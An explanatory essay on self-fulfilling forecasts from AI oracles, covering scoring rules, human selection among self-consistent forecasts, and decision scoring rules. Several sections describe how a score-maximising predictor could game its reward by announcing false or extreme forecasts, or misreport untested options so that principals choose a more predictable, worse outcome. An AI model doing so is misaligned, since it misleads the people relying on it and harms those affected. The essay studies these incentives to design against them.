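# Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts: designs that take the choice away from the predictor

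## Why one question can have several correct forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true at least partly because people act on it. The usual example is a bank. If depositors read that a bank is likely to fail, many withdraw their money, which can bring the bank down. If they read that it is safe, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would have turned out right. Forecasts can also defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports an empty road and so sends drivers onto it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call both effects performativity, along with any other causal influence of a prediction on what it predicts.

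Economists and sociologists have worried about this problem for a century. More recently, AI safety researchers began studying it because one proposal for making powerful AI less dangerous is to build an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. If people trust an oracle, its answers still affect the world. In a forum post on oracles, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Something has to determine which prediction the oracle gives. One could ask it to choose whichever is better for humanity, but then it would need the right values, and people wanted an oracle so that they wouldn't have to depend on that.

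Several designs are meant to take this choice away from the predictor, by letting people pick from a list, drawing lots, fixing a rule or a forecast in advance, or asking for a range. Whether they work depends on why several forecasts can be correct, and on how a predictor would choose among those forecasts if left alone.

### When a public prediction can be right

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it predicted and so make itself wrong. Two replies appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may lead voters to flock to the leading candidate or rally to the one who is behind.

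Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones. A private prediction doesn't affect events, so it only has to match the silent baseline, which is the event's probability if nobody announces a forecast. A public prediction has to match a probability it helped produce. The reaction function f describes this effect, with f(p) being the event's probability if someone announces the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, when f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it.

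Does such a forecast always exist? For a single probability the proof needs only a pencil. Draw a square with the announced forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability up the side, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve of f starts somewhere on the left edge, which means on or above the diagonal's lower corner, and it ends somewhere on the right edge, on or below the upper corner. Nobody can draw a line from one edge to the other without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Every point of contact is a self-consistent forecast. (With more than two outcomes the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is what the 1954 papers used.)

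The proof assumes that f has no jumps. If f does jump, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published chance of a run reaches 50%, so that the chance is 10% after any such forecast and 80% after any lower one. Every published forecast would then be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct forecast exists, there may be nobody who can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole of f, including how far people will believe the announcement.

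Later work is more encouraging on that last point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that learning algorithms can efficiently find accurate predictors from observed outcomes, without knowing how people react to forecasts and even if those reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. His predictors make many forecasts about many cases, and may randomise. But he also showed that being right after the fact is a weak requirement, by constructing a case in which such a predictor matches the outcomes perfectly but explains none of the variation in them, while other predictors would have done far better.

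The pencil argument has a second weakness, which is the one that matters for the choice between forecasts. It shows that f meets the diagonal at least once, but gives no reason to expect only one meeting point. There can be only one if f is always less steep than the diagonal, so that raising the forecast by one point always raises the true probability by at most some fixed fraction of a point (this is Banach's fixed-point theorem). Several forecasts can therefore be correct only if people amplify what they read. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone were a hermit, f would slope downwards and cross the rising diagonal only once.

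### The bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on the bank. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take it into account when they decide whether to withdraw. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The curve is made up rather than fitted to real depositors, but its formula makes the self-consistent forecasts easy to find. The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so f(p) = p at those three values. Every other forecast is wrong. If the newspaper prints 30%, the chance of a run is 24.6%. If it prints 75%, the chance is about 77%. Printing 0% still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, and printing 100% makes the chance 94.6%. The curve can cross the diagonal three times because it is steeper than the diagonal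 between 0.3 and about 0.77.

Of the three crossings, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, meaning that repeated re-forecasting from nearby returns to them, and 0.6 is unstable, because re-forecasting moves away from it. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, works out the chance of a run that this forecast produces, prints the new number, and repeats the process. Starting from 0.2, it would print 0.158, then 0.129, then 0.113, closing in on 0.1. Starting from 0.5, it would print 0.476, then 0.446, then 0.410, and would also end up at 0.1, but more slowly. Starting from 0.65, it would rise to 0.9.

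The slope of f at the crossing decides this. A small error in the forecast gets multiplied by roughly the slope at each round. The slopes are 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so errors shrink at the outer two and grow at the middle one. An unstable forecast is no less correct than a stable one. If the newspaper prints exactly 60%, the chance of a run is exactly 60%. (Readers who go on to the technical literature will meet the phrase "performatively stable", which covers every self-consistent forecast, 0.6 included.)

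If a newspaper printed 0.9 as the probability of a run at each of a hundred such banks, it could expect about ninety runs. If it printed 0.1, it could expect about ten. Its record would look excellent either way, and a reader could not tell from it that the choice of forecast had made a difference of about eighty runs.

### What a proper score pays for

An AI predictor's choice among the three depends on what people reward it for. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a formula that sets the forecaster's reward based on the forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the event. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

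The quadratic score is a common example. A forecaster who announces p receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the run happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not. Let q be the true chance of a run. Some rearranging turns the expected score into

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The term 2(p − q)² penalizes error. The term q² + (1 − q)² measures how predictable the event is. It equals 1 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and falls to 0.5 for a coin toss. A weather forecaster cannot affect q, only the penalty, and so does best by setting p equal to q. For the newspaper's AI, q is f(p), so its choice of p also affects the predictability term.

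At a self-consistent forecast, the penalty is zero and the expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at 0.1, 0.52 at 0.6 and 0.82 at 0.9. A predictor that could choose only among these three forecasts would never announce 0.6, and would have no reason to prefer an unlikely bank run (0.1) to a probable one (0.9), or the reverse.

The low score of the middle forecast has nothing to do with the quadratic rule in particular. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, in the supplement to their paper, that under any strictly proper rule the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is an extreme one. The proof is short. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight-line function of q. Since honesty is always the best report, G is the upper edge of all those straight lines, and so it curves upwards: between any two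 of its points it lies below the line that joins them. Now 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and in fact 0.6 = 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9. Therefore

G(0.6) < 0.375 G(0.1) + 0.625 G(0.9).

The right-hand side is an average of G(0.1) and G(0.9), so it cannot exceed both. At least one of the outer forecasts must therefore score more than 0.6 does.

The scoring rule determines which of the outer two forecasts scores higher. The quadratic score treats the two outcomes alike, so it produces a tie here. So does the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An asymmetric rule can be strictly proper and still give higher scores to honest forecasts near 1 than to those near 0. Under such a rule the predictor scores better if the run happens, even if nobody who chose the rule intended that.

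### The best-scoring report is usually not self-consistent

So far the predictor has had to choose among forecasts that come true. Without that restriction, the tie at 0.82 breaks in the wrong direction, towards a run. A score-maximising predictor picks the report with the highest expected score, counting the report's own effect on the event. It would announce that a run is certain, and the true chance would then be 0.946. The more predictable outcome raises the expected score from 0.82 to 0.898, and the penalty for being off by 0.054 is about 0.006, which leaves 0.892. The best report at the calm end is about 0.03, and it scores only 0.844.

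| Announced forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Slope of f there | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.265 | 0.892 |

The panic end wins here only because this curve lies a little closer to the diagonal at the top than at the bottom. With a mirror-image curve, the predictor would forecast perfect safety. The exaggeration has a more general cause. Suppose the predictor raises its report slightly above an accurate forecast of 0.9. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the increase, while the gain from predictability grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always improves the score. The argument fails only in special cases, such as when f is exactly flat at the self-consistent forecast, or when that forecast sits exactly at the minimum of G, which is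 0.5 for the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

Even when a question has only one self-consistent forecast, a predictor can sometimes score higher by announcing a different one that shifts the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a reaction function that starts just above zero, rises with a slope slightly below 1 until it reaches 0.8, and stays there. With a slope of 0.97, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic score. Announcing 0 leads to a true chance of 0.024 and earns 0.952. That forecast is nearly accurate, but it moves the event's probability almost as far as it can go.

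Errors also occur in less contrived cases. For yes-or-no questions with a linear reaction function, the best-scoring report can differ from the truth by as much as half the slope, so a forecast with modest influence (a slope of 0.2) can be off by ten percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated random linear reactions for questions with five possible outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true distribution was 0.10. These are toy simulations, and real reaction functions could produce smaller or larger errors.

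The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. On the bank curve, a predictor scored by the logarithmic rule, which penalizes false certainty without limit, does best by reporting a probability near 0.97, where the true chance of a run is about 0.94. This error is smaller than under the quadratic score, but the outcome is about as bad for depositors.

For yes-or-no questions, if there is a limit on how steep f can be, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a self-consistent forecast as one likes. No rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and they doubt that one could train a model, or pay a person, on such terms. Such a rule is also still strictly proper, so it still favors extreme forecasts.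 The rule in their proof gives the greatest reward to the highest self-consistent forecast, which for the bank is 0.9.

### The selection step

In the bank example, a score-maximising predictor may announce a false forecast, and a better scoring rule can reduce that problem. But even a predictor that never announced a false forecast would still have three to choose from, the best with a 10% chance of a run and the worst with a 90% chance. The selection step is whatever determines which self-consistent forecast is published. The selection can be made by a model maximising its score, by a person, by a random draw or by a written rule.

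Sometimes it is hard to say that anyone chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts. Not every training method produces a predictor that maximises its score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that one common method adjusts each forecast towards the outcome that followed, treating that outcome as given, and so pushes the model towards self-consistent forecasts. Methods that learn directly which reports earn high scores push it towards the best-scoring report instead. They regard the first kind of training as probably safer, because the model then does not steer towards any particular outcome. Even so, something determines which forecast results. On the bank curve, re-forecasting ends in calm if it starts below 0.6 and in a probable run if it starts above. The starting value therefore determines the result, and someone may have entered it without thinking about it.

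Any design that claims to take the choice away from the predictor must be judged on who or what then selects the forecast, and on what readers lose. A predictor that no longer picks the final forecast may still decide which forecasts are listed or where a range ends, and so can determine the result as surely as before. Depositors who read an accurate forecast of 10% have a number they can act on, about their own bank, on the day they need it. A design can remove the predictor's influence but leave them with a vaguer number, a wrong one, or one that describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

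## Listing every self-consistent forecast and letting people choose

When three forecasts about a bank would each come true if printed, the most direct way to stop the predictor from choosing among them is to show all three to a person, who picks one for the newspaper to print. The predictor only estimates what would follow from each forecast.

The idea of leaving the decision with the user goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could be a "tool" rather than an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* discusses Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which works out information and displays it for a person to use or ignore. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the listing design. It describes a "Scientist AI" that predicts but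 has no goals of its own, and surrounding software, the scaffold, that picks among self-consistent forecasts by "explicit, audited criteria". A person's decision could serve as the criterion, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the Scientist AI program as leaving this step to audited human judgement.

### How to make the list

The program first asks the model how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed various forecasts, such as 0% or 25%. Each answer is one value of the reaction function f.

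"If the newspaper prints 90%" can be read as evidence or as an intervention, and the two readings give different answers. As evidence, a headline of 90% suggests that the newspaper has found something wrong with the bank's loans, which would make a run likely whatever depositors read. As an intervention, it means that somebody sets the printed number to 90%, which changes readers' reactions but not the quality of the loans. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to use the second meaning, so that a hypothetical report can change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. Depositors may still infer from the headline that the loans are bad, and the model has to allow for that inference because it is part of their reaction. They suggest that one way to teach this is to include small artificial cases in the training data in which a prediction affects its own outcome.

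Ordinary code can then search for the self-consistent forecasts. For the bank, five questions are enough to locate all three.

| Hypothetical forecast p | Model's answer f(p) | f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.199 | −0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.75 | 0.772 | +0.022 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The sign in the last column changes three times, so there is a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 0.25, another between 0.5 and 0.75, and a third between 0.75 and 1. The code repeatedly halves each interval, keeping the half in which the sign changes. Eight halvings narrow an interval to less than 0.001, so the code needs 29 questions in all to produce the full list of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

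A coarser search could miss self-consistent forecasts without any warning. If the code checked only 0, 0.5 and 1, it would find one sign change in f(p) − p and list only 0.1. Ruling out missed forecasts requires a limit on how abruptly depositors react. On this curve, f(p) − p never changes by more than about 1.035 points for each point of p, so the gap of 5.1 points at 0.25 excludes any self-consistent forecast between about 0.20 and 0.30. With enough checks, the code can rule out everything except small neighborhoods around the three crossings. For a real bank, nobody has the formula, so the limit would be a guess about depositors.

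The chooser needs more than three numbers, so the model also predicts the consequences of each entry, such as what depositors would lose and whether other banks would suffer. The list should include the option of printing nothing, along with the silent baseline. The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues describe can withhold a prediction.

They also consider questions that have no self-consistent forecast. For these, the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to being right, but even that can be far off. In the earlier example of a regulator who steps in once the published chance of a run reaches 50%, the closest forecast is just under 50%. The chance of a run after that forecast is 80%, so publishing no forecast would probably serve depositors better.

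Later forecasts complicate the hypothetical questions. Suppose the newspaper publishes every week and the question is whether a run will happen this month. The effect of printing 10% today then depends on which forecast somebody chooses from next week's list. If the model assumes that next week's choice will be calm, today's f is lower than if it assumes an alarming one, so part of the choice is made before anyone sees today's list. In the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by John_Maxwell (2019), a forum post about a fictional prediction machine, one reader describes an extreme case in which a predictor comes to model itself as a box that always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. It forecasts on that assumption and turns out to be right. The reader's partial remedy is to ask only what will happen if one acts immediately, before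 any new information can arrive. The newspaper can similarly specify its later conduct by asking for the chance of a run if it prints 10% today and nothing more this month.

### The case for a human choice

All the forecasts on the list are correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on which outcome people would rather have, which is a question about values. An oracle could make that choice only if somebody first specified what is better for humanity. People choosing from a list don't need to write down a general standard in advance, because they can prefer ten expected runs to ninety without a theory of welfare.

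In Heitzig's example, a startup founder has an especially clear claim to choose the forecast. She asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that forecast come true, and 0.8 also works, but precariously. An oracle that picks any of these is "making a decision about the founder's world on grounds the question never supplied". Heitzig takes this as a reason to report a range, but it is also a reason to ask the founder which forecast she wants announced.

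The design also means that the chooser never has to lie. An official who wants calm but has only one forecast, an alarming one, must either give up calm or lie. If the list also includes a calmer forecast that would be correct once published, the official can truthfully publish that one. Some forecast gets selected even without a list, possibly by accident, and a list makes the selection a decision that others can examine.

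All of this assumes the entries are honest, but a predictor that expects people to choose among them may have a reason to distort them.

### A published list is itself a forecast

A driver who ignores a route on Google Maps usually loses nothing by having seen it, but depositors who see a list of possible futures for their bank may act on the list. The function f covers only single printed numbers, so it can't be used to predict what happens if the newspaper prints "10%, 60% or 90%".

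Heitzig deals with this by defining a reaction to every set of probabilities that an oracle could announce, as well as to every single number. At a minimum, the probability that results from publishing a set should be in that set. The bank's list could easily fail this test. If depositors average the three entries, they will behave as though the newspaper had printed 53%, and the chance of a run will be about 52%, which is not on the list. If they act on the worst entry, the chance will be 90%, which is on the list but which a sensible chooser would have avoided. I expect many depositors to react the second way, since withdrawing money for a month costs a little interest, while leaving it in a failing bank may cost much more.

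The remedy is to show the list only to a few officials and show depositors only the number those officials pick. Depositors may still know that somebody picked it, and they may trust a reassuring number less for that reason. The hypothetical questions therefore have to describe the real procedure, including what depositors know about it. If depositors discount any reassuring number that officials have picked, printing 10% might lead to a 30% chance of a run, so 10% would not be self-consistent and the search would not list it. If the search does list 10%, a depositor who understands the procedure has no reason to doubt it, because the model's estimate already accounts for that understanding.

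Separation creates its own problems. The chooser knows the forecast before everyone else does, and in the stock-market example could buy shares and then announce the rise. Auditors need to see the list, but a leak would have the same effect as publishing it, so the record probably has to stay sealed until the event is over. Sometimes separation is impossible, because Heitzig's founder can hide the list from her investors but not from herself, and how hard she works may depend on having seen the 0.1. Somebody else could choose for her, but the design was supposed to give her that decision.

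### Long lists

If a bank has three self-consistent forecasts, the list has three entries. For ten unrelated banks with three forecasts each, the list has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, entries, one for each combination. A person who spent one minute on each entry, eight hours a day, would need 123 days to go through them all.

If the banks are unrelated, the chooser can be shown ten lists of three forecasts, one for each bank, and read thirty entries instead of 59,049 combinations. This works as long as the chooser can judge each bank separately. That may not be possible if, for example, a rescue fund can cover two failures but not nine, because the risk worth accepting at one bank then depends on the choices made for the others.

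If the banks affect each other, separate lists no longer work, though there may be fewer combinations. Suppose depositors at all ten banks react to the average of the ten printed forecasts, according to the same curve f. Every bank then has the same chance of a run, so in any correct set of forecasts all ten numbers must be equal, and only three sets remain. Other connections between the banks can leave many more. Some questions even have infinitely many correct forecasts, because if people follow the announcement exactly over some range, every number in that range is correct.

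Somebody has to shorten a long list, and any way of doing so favors some outcomes. Keeping only the stable forecasts would cut the 59,049 combinations to 1,024. One practical reason to do this is that a newspaper that updates its forecast every day will tend to drift away from an unstable one. But the unstable forecast may be the one people want. In the stock-market example, a forecast of steady prices could be self-consistent but unstable, and the filter would leave only a boom and a crash to choose from. Ranking the entries by expected score isn't neutral either, because proper scoring rules favor extreme forecasts.

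The best available answer is to have people write the shortening rule in advance and let others inspect it. Bengio and colleagues already include a safety check that blocks a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of staying silent. Such a rule still selects among forecasts, and the more it removes, the closer the people writing it come to having to specify what is better for humanity, which the list was meant to spare them.

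### Finding one forecast and finding them all

A list also has to be practical to compute. This is easy for a single probability, which took only 29 questions. For ten connected banks, testing every combination of the same five values would take 5¹⁰ questions, nearly ten million, before any halving.

Cleverer methods probably can't remove the difficulty in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is to find a predictor that remains the best one for the data it produces. When the predictor minimizes squared error, this is the same as finding a self-consistent forecast, and the strength of the feedback is the steepest slope of the reaction function. Below a strength of 1, repeated re-forecasting quickly converges on the answer. Slightly above 1, finding even one approximate answer is PPAD-complete,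 meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that an efficient method exists. With an error tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's measure, the hardness result holds at a strength of about 1.07, even if people react linearly.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't rest on any unproven assumption. If a method learns about the reaction only by trying out predictors and seeing what retraining produces, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of quantities involved. Real questions may be easier, but lists are useful only where the feedback is strong enough for the hard cases to appear. Below the threshold of 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, so no list is needed.

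Finding every self-consistent forecast is at least as hard as finding one, and it also requires knowing when the list is complete. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) showed in *Nash and correlated equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium. The result carries over to forecasts because the function John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist can serve as a reaction function, and its self-consistent points are exactly the equilibria of the game. So for large sets of connected questions, there is no known efficient way, in general, to check that a list is complete. Perdomo's efficient learning methods don't help here because they produce one accurate predictor rather than every self-consistent forecast.

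In practice, a long list would be incomplete, and the search method would determine which forecasts are missing. Suppose the code looks for the bank's self-consistent forecasts by re-forecasting from random starting values. It will reach 0.1 from 60% of them and 0.9 from the other 40%, and it will practically never find 0.6. After five starts, there is an 8% chance that it has missed 0.9 and a 1% chance that it has missed 0.1. In the second case, the chooser would see only the forecast of a 90% chance of a run and would have no reason to suspect that a 10% forecast was also self-consistent.

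### Order, defaults and wording

Even a short, complete list can influence what the reader chooses. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to raise its share from half of people to three quarters. The results varied widely, and in two studies preselection lowered uptake. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily see a highlighted entry on a trusted AI's list as a recommendation.

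Wording can matter as much. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics were given as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics were given as death rates. Physicians were no less susceptible than patients. People might likewise respond differently to "a 10% chance of a run" and "a 90% chance that the bank stays open".

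These experiments did not involve officials comparing forecasts, and the order of the entries seems unlikely to lead many people to prefer ninety bank runs to ten. The danger is greater when the options are close, or when each involves a different kind of harm. As simple precautions, the program can leave every entry unselected, shuffle the order for each chooser, and state each probability both as the chance that the event happens and as the chance that it doesn't. If several people choose separately from differently ordered lists, comparing their choices will show how much the order mattered. Shuffling prevents the predictor from using order to get a particular result, although order can still influence each person's choice.

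The descriptions of consequences are harder to make neutral. If the model writes them freely, it chooses which consequences to mention and how vividly to describe them. A fixed form, with the same questions answered in numbers for every entry, leaves it much less room to slant them. People then have to decide what goes on the form, and one that covers depositors' losses but not the cost to taxpayers favors one side.

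### Whose choice it is

Saying that people are entitled to choose is a complete answer only if they agree, and in the bank example they may not. Depositors and shareholders will usually want the calm forecast, while an investor who has bet against the bank gains from a run. The calm forecast isn't always in the public interest either. If the bank is insolvent, a calm forecast may keep it open while its losses grow, and the agency that insures deposits may prefer that it fail early. A newspaper editor has no obvious right to settle this. A regulator has a better claim, but its choice of forecast could change the number of runs by about eighty for every hundred such banks, without its publishing a false number. An audit can reveal which criteria the regulator used, but people still have to decide whose criteria should count.

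Several choosers may also act at once. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices, and that each oracle has to account for the other's published prediction. If each oracle gave its company a list of self-consistent forecasts, each list would be correct only for a particular choice by the other company. The companies would have to coordinate their choices, or one would have to publish first.

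Voting is the natural way to settle a disagreement, and for one bank it may work well. If everyone has a favorite probability and likes the others less the further they are from it, the median voter's favorite beats every alternative in a majority vote. With several connected questions, there may be no such winner. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, have one bank each, and there are three self-consistent sets of forecasts, each of which makes a run likely at one bank and unlikely at the other two. Every town most wants to avoid a run at its own bank. Because of where their businesses keep their money, A would rather have the run in B than in C, B would rather have it in C than in A, and C would rather have it in A than in B. By two votes to one, a run in A then beats a run in B, a run in B beats a run in C, and a run in C beats a run in A. If the towns vote on two of the options and then put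 the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides which town is likely to have the run.

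## How people's choices affect the predictor's honesty

When officials choose from the bank's list, they rely on some predictions that nobody can check. The model has predicted what would happen if the newspaper printed 10%, 60% or 90%. The newspaper will print only one of these numbers, and what happens next can show only whether the prediction for that number was right. This makes the choice a decision problem, in which a principal (the officials) picks one of several actions, here the number to print, after an expert (the model) predicts what each would lead to. These forecasts are called conditional predictions because each applies only if the principal takes a particular action.

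Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a forecast affects the world only through people's responses to it, so a conditional forecast, which takes the response as given, can't change its own outcome. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right for these patients, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which means they don't get the extra care. Two conditional forecasts, 90% without the care and 20% with it, would both be right and would show the doctors what to do, but a predictor can score higher by giving a different pair.

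### A false report that nobody tests

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 10% of the time. The principal wants success, takes whichever option has the higher forecast, and applies the quadratic score to the forecast for that option.

| Report for A | Report for B | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 0.52 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 0.82 |
| 60% | 61% | B | 0.30 |

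If the expert reports honestly, the principal chooses A, which is hard to predict, and the expert scores only 0.52. If the expert reports A's chances as 5%, the principal chooses B, and the expert scores 0.82 for an accurate forecast of B. The false report about A doesn't lower the score because nobody tries A. Exaggerating B's chances would also make the principal choose B, but the exaggerated forecast would be scored against B's outcome and receive only 0.30. The expert therefore does best by understating the good option's chances. In the intensive care unit, it would report that extra care raises the risk above 90%.

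The bank's list offers the same opportunity. If the model answers honestly, the officials print 10% and the model scores 0.82. But if it answered that the chance of a run would exceed the printed number for every number below 100%, and that printing 100% would make a run certain, the search would find 100% as the only self-consistent forecast. If the model also made printing nothing look worse, the officials would print 100% and the model would score 0.892, the same as if it had chosen the forecast itself. About 95 of every hundred such banks would suffer a run, and nobody would learn that only ten would have done so if the officials had printed 10%.

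Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that the problem extends beyond the quadratic score. If a principal always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, guarantees both that the principal gets the best option and that the expert is honest about it. The function G from the first section, the expected score of an honest forecaster, helps to explain why. By misreporting the other options, an expert can usually steer the principal to the option with the highest G. Under a symmetric rule, G is as high for a 10% chance of success as for a 90% chance, and lower in between, so it can't rank options by their chance of success, as a principal who wants success would.

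### Taking every option some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, asked when experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option, so that any false report lowers their expected score. They found that, apart from rare exceptions with a single expert, the principal must take every option with positive probability. If the principal never takes one option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report. The same report is then best for both, so at least one of them isn't reporting what it believes.

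Randomising is not enough by itself. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking option with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. Honest reports then earn 0.535 on average, while reporting A as 5% earns about 0.775. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the score by the probability of the option taken. An honest expert now expects

0.95 × (0.52 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.82 / 0.05) = 1.34.

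The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. The false report about A lowers the total to 0.735. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same weighting to score learning agents that advise on repeated choices.

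The drawback is that the principal must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts show to be worse. Officials who printed 10% at 98 of a hundred banks, 60% at one and 90% at another would expect 11.3 runs instead of 10. They could make the bad announcements rarer, but the scores for them would grow in proportion, so an announcement with a one-in-a-million chance would carry a million times the usual score. Hudson adds that a model trained this way would need an enormous number of examples to learn from such rare tests. The officials must also be willing to print 90% when it is drawn. The expert only has to believe that they would, but if they wouldn't, a capable predictor may guess so.

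### What one expert will reveal if the choice is deterministic

A principal who won't randomise can still get useful information from a single expert by using an asymmetric score. Suppose the expert scores 2p − p² if the project succeeds and −p² if it fails. The expected score is then q² − (p − q)². An honest expert expects 0.36 if the principal takes A and 0.01 if she takes B, and so no longer has any reason to hide A.

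In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret all such rules as selling the expert shares in the principal's project. In this example, each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price rises as the expert buys more. The expert stops buying when the next share would cost more than 0.6, which reveals its forecast. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best option. They prove that a principal who chooses deterministically can give the expert strict incentives to be honest about which option is best and about that option's expected utility, but not about other features of the outcome. If she also rewarded accuracy about, say, whether a bank run would spread to other banks, the expert would favor options that made this easy to predict.

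The problem with an oracle is that someone has to say how good the outcomes are. The principal doesn't need a complete formula in advance, because she can rate the one outcome that occurs. Hudson objects that the outcome may change what she wants or her ability to report it. A powerful predictor rewarded for high ratings could increase its reward by recommending whatever produces them, whether or not the outcome is good.

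In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the principal divides the work between two experts. The principal follows the first expert's recommendation and rewards that expert according to the resulting utility. The second expert forecasts the outcome of the recommended action and receives an ordinary quadratic score. It has no reason to distort its forecast because it can't affect the choice. For the bank, though, this arrangement would give the selection step back to a model, because the first expert would recommend which number to print.

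### Two predictors in competition

Adding experts doesn't automatically restore honesty. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company picks wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

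Hudson avoids this by having two or more predictors with the same information forecast every option. Each one's score for the option taken is its own ordinary score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the quadratic score, the first one's expected score is

2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the option taken and q is its true chance of success. The predictability term, q² + (1 − q)², has cancelled because both predictors receive it. If both are honest, each expects 0 whether the principal takes A or B, so neither gains by steering her towards the more predictable option. Making the outcome less predictable doesn't help either, because it lowers both scores equally.

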